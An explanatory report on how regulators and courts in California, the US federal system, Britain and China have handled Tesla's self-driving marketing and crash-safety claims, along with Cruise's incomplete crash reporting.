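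An administrative law judge, who decides disputes involving state agencies, heard the case in July 2025 and considered Tesla's wording and surveys of how people understood it. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge's conclusion that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge also found that "Autopilot" was not plainly false, but that Tesla had used its ambiguity to mislead people. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name "Full Self-Driving" literally, but the judge thought a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with this feature could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", according to the Daily Dot.

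The judge also rejected the argument about future capability, because Tesla had written in the present tense that the system "is designed" to make whole trips. Tesla's warnings about supervision weren't a sufficient defense either. The DMV had argued from the start that they contradicted the advertising without making it any less misleading. A customer who reads a bold heading and skips the small print is still misled, and the DMV didn't have to show that anyone had crashed as a result.

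The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Its factory in Fremont builds around half a million vehicles a year and employs about 20,000 people, so a suspension would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the advertising. The judge replied that without such a threat there was no reason to think Tesla would stop the misleading advertising. But the judge refused to order compensation for customers, because nobody had established how much they had lost.

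On December 16, 2025, the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so that suspension won't take effect. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its sales licence suspended. On February 17, 2026, the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

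Tesla therefore did not have to stop sales for even a day. It also kept most of the name the judge had called unambiguously false, because the DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as a sufficient correction.

In a complaint dated February 13, Tesla argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). It asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The court does not appear to have ruled. Tesla probably cares about the finding because people suing it over the same software can cite it.

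The DMV ruled on what the names implied the cars could do and never examined whether cars using FSD crash less often than others. Even if a car crashed a tenth as often as the average vehicle, "Full Self-Driving" would be just as misleading a name if somebody still had to watch the road. Crash comparisons need to be checked separately, whatever the product is called.

### Why car buyers have found it harder

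Tesla customers have made a similar accusation in a federal lawsuit in California. They say Tesla wrongly claimed on its website that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving, which persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of California buyers sue together in a class action. On October 16, 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision.

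The appeals judges objected that the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the claim was false. The case is still pending, but for now the buyers can't pursue their claims jointly.

Tesla's unusual way of advertising makes it harder for buyers to prove they saw the claim. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, notes that the company doesn't pay for traditional advertising and instead reaches customers through its website, social media, sales events and Musk's personal account. Exposure would be easy to prove if Tesla had printed the hardware claim on a form that every buyer signed. But one buyer may have read the web page, another may have relied on a post by Musk, and a third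 may have bought the software on a friend's recommendation.

Electrek had expected the DMV's ruling to help these buyers. It still may, but a finding about what a reasonable customer would believe doesn't show what thousands of actual customers read. The procedural question matters because few people will pay a lawyer to recover the price of one software package.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the state DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the incident but paused it before the dragging.

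Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA. Its written report the next day described the collision but not the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November it admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms for three years. California's Public Utilities Commission separately collected $112,500.

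A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate gave a milder account in January 2024. It reported that employees had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but that poor internet connections had kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. A bad connection might explain what happened in a video meeting, but it doesn't explain why the written report was incomplete.

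Omitting the dragging would barely have affected Cruise's crash statistics. The record would still show one crash and one badly injured pedestrian, with a human driver mostly to blame for the first impact. But Cruise had concealed what its software did after that impact, which was what the company could fix and what investigators most needed to know. Outside researchers, such as those at IIHS, also depend on these reports.

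The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, or 0.02 percent of the more than $10 billion that General Motors put into Cruise. Losing the permits cost far more, since Cruise never got them back. Earlier, in August 2023, after Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire truck, the DMV only persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit.

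Since April 2026 the DMV has also been able to limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. These smaller penalties could make enforcement more likely, because an agency may hesitate to impose one that would shut a company down. The order that took Waymo's cars off freeways in November but left them on city streets is an example of a smaller penalty.

### What investors have to prove

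Two pension and benefit funds in Oakland County, Michigan, led a lawsuit accusing Tesla and Musk of misleading shareholders about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed it in September 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), and the panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

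American securities law gives companies more protection for forecasts than for statements of fact. A company generally isn't liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, a rule called the safe harbor. Nor is it liable for "puffery", optimism too vague for an investor to rely on, such as "We are confident in our technology". A claim like "Our cars drove a million miles last year without a crash" is a statement of fact, because somebody could check it.

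Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the first judge found most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general, or not false when Tesla made them. According to an extract in Electrek, the judge found Musk's expressions of confidence about progress by the end of the year too general.

The appeals judges sorted the statements into three groups and rejected the investors' case on each.

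| Statements about | What the investors argued | Why the judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Musk exaggerated how safe the software was | Tesla said the car needed "a fully attentive driver", so Musk was comparing drivers who had the software with drivers who didn't |
| Capability | Musk implied that the cars were already autonomous by calling them "capable of zero intervention drives" | Musk also said that he still had to intervene |
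| Timing | Musk gave investors false dates for full autonomy | At least four of the eight statements were opinions, and the investors gave no good reason to think that Musk didn't believe them |

The investors also cited letters in which Tesla had described its progress to California's regulators. The judges said that letters from late 2020 and March 2021 couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements were false. Tesla had told the regulators only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his dates were impossible.

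Even if the investors had proved a statement false, they would also have had to give strong grounds for thinking that the company meant to deceive them or was "deliberately reckless". Musk had sold a large share of the stock available to him, which might suggest a motive, but he sold it after the bad news had come out, and the judges noted that he needed cash to buy Twitter.

Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that its technology might not develop as quickly as planned, and the judges in this case thought this made an intention to deceive less likely. Similar warnings had failed in California, where they mattered much less because the DMV didn't need to prove such an intention.

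Musk's lawyers also argued that some of his claims about Autopilot's safety were corporate optimism that nobody could objectively verify. That seems at odds with Tesla's public claim to have "incontrovertible data" about lives saved, although the lawyers were not necessarily discussing that claim. Customers have no reason to rely on a safety claim that can't be verified.

The decision doesn't set a precedent, and it covers only statements made before Tesla's "10x safer" claim of 2025. That claim contains a number, which makes it harder to dismiss as vague. Musk's statement in January 2026 that Tesla had 500 robotaxis was about the present, so the safe harbor for forecasts shouldn't protect it. Anyone who sued over either statement would still have to show that the speaker knew it was wrong or was reckless, and that it cost investors money.

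### The $243 million verdict in Florida

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third.

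The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's one-third share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. These make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million total.

The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers properly, not whether Tesla had broken an advertising law. The victims' lawyers used Tesla's marketing as evidence about the driver's state of mind, arguing that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements had led drivers to trust the software too much. The driver testified that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. Tesla answered that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

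Juries don't explain their verdicts, so no one can say how much of the award was due to Tesla's marketing. The marketing evidence probably mattered most to the punitive damages, because the victims' lawyers could use it to argue that Tesla had knowingly encouraged drivers to take risks. The driver's evidence is also open to doubt, since blaming the software was in his interest.

Tesla has appealed, and Reuters reports that it has settled several similar cases without disclosing the terms. It settled another in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements compensate families sooner but leave the public without a verdict on what Tesla told its customers.

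### Who checks a crash statistic

A claim that a car is seven times safer concerns both NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but neither has publicly judged such a claim by Tesla. NHTSA referred Reuters's questions to the FTC, which declined to comment. By May 2026, the FTC had brought no case against Tesla, although consumer groups and senators had called on it to investigate.

The FTC would be well placed to bring a case. Under its rules, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for any factual claim before they publish it. To challenge "7x less likely to be involved in an accident", the FTC could ask what evidence Tesla had for that comparison when it posted the claim. It wouldn't have to prove that FSD is dangerous. Tesla would have to defend comparing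 its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The comparison within its own fleet would be easier to defend.

A first case might not cost the company much, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. It can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. Such an order would still be useful, because other companies would learn what evidence they need before they advertise a crash rate.

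Senators Markey and Blumenthal took their complaint to NHTSA instead. In a letter dated June 16, 2026, which Senator Markey's office published, they described the statistical flaws in Tesla's comparison and asked the agency to answer five questions by July 6. They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the data behind them. Two more questions concerned Tesla's five-second window and the crashes its data transmission may miss. Finally, they asked why NHTSA lets Tesla withhold so much of its crash reports, given that the agency's chief counsel decides what counts as confidential.

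The senators also asked NHTSA to require every company to report how many miles its vehicles drive, how many vehicles it has, the types of road they use, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They wanted companies to report incidents without crashes as well, including traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. They pointed out that a company can comply fully with the current reporting order and still misrepresent how safe its cars are.

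NHTSA had turned down a similar request for mileage three weeks earlier. By early December, there appears to have been no public reply to the senators or new federal rule requiring mileage.

Tesla's FSD mileage alone would let outsiders make a useful but incomplete check. They could divide it by the number of crashes Tesla reports to NHTSA and compare the result with Tesla's own figure. Disclosing the methods would help more with checking the crash rate for human drivers, where most of the known errors are.

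The strongest argument against the senators' proposal is that checking advertisements would take time from NHTSA's engineers and investigators, whose job is to find dangerous cars. But the agency could publish the mileage and let others check the advertisements. The FTC can demand a company's data when it investigates, so it can act without a federal mileage rule.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 restricts how businesses can describe a car, even if no customer has complained. Under the Act, the government will authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching the road. A business commits an offence if it uses certain protected terms for a car that the government hasn't authorised, or if its marketing is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

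Ministers have to list the protected terms in regulations. They consulted on a list in 2025 and planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Once the offences apply, a prosecutor whose case involves a listed term won't need the surveys and arguments about ambiguity that California's case involved. That case took four and a half years from the start of the investigation to a ruling. A company can avoid the listed terms by inventing a new name, which is presumably why the Act also includes the broader offence of confusing people.

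China acted faster than California. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance until seconds before it crashed. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers at a meeting to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" and to describe the features as driver assistance. That August, the ministry and the market regulator proposed a formal notice against exaggerated claims and names that suggest a car drives itself. Instructions given at a meeting can change advertising within weeks, but companies have less chance to contest them than Tesla had in California.

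Both countries aimed these measures at what a company says its car can do. They rely mainly on ordinary advertising rules for crash statistics. China's advertising law requires figures in advertisements to be accurate and sourced. Britain's advertising code requires companies to hold evidence for factual claims before they publish them, and the Advertising Standards Authority can tell a company to withdraw a claim it can't support. A carmaker that advertised "seven times safer" in Britain would have to produce its evidence if somebody complained, whatever it called the software.
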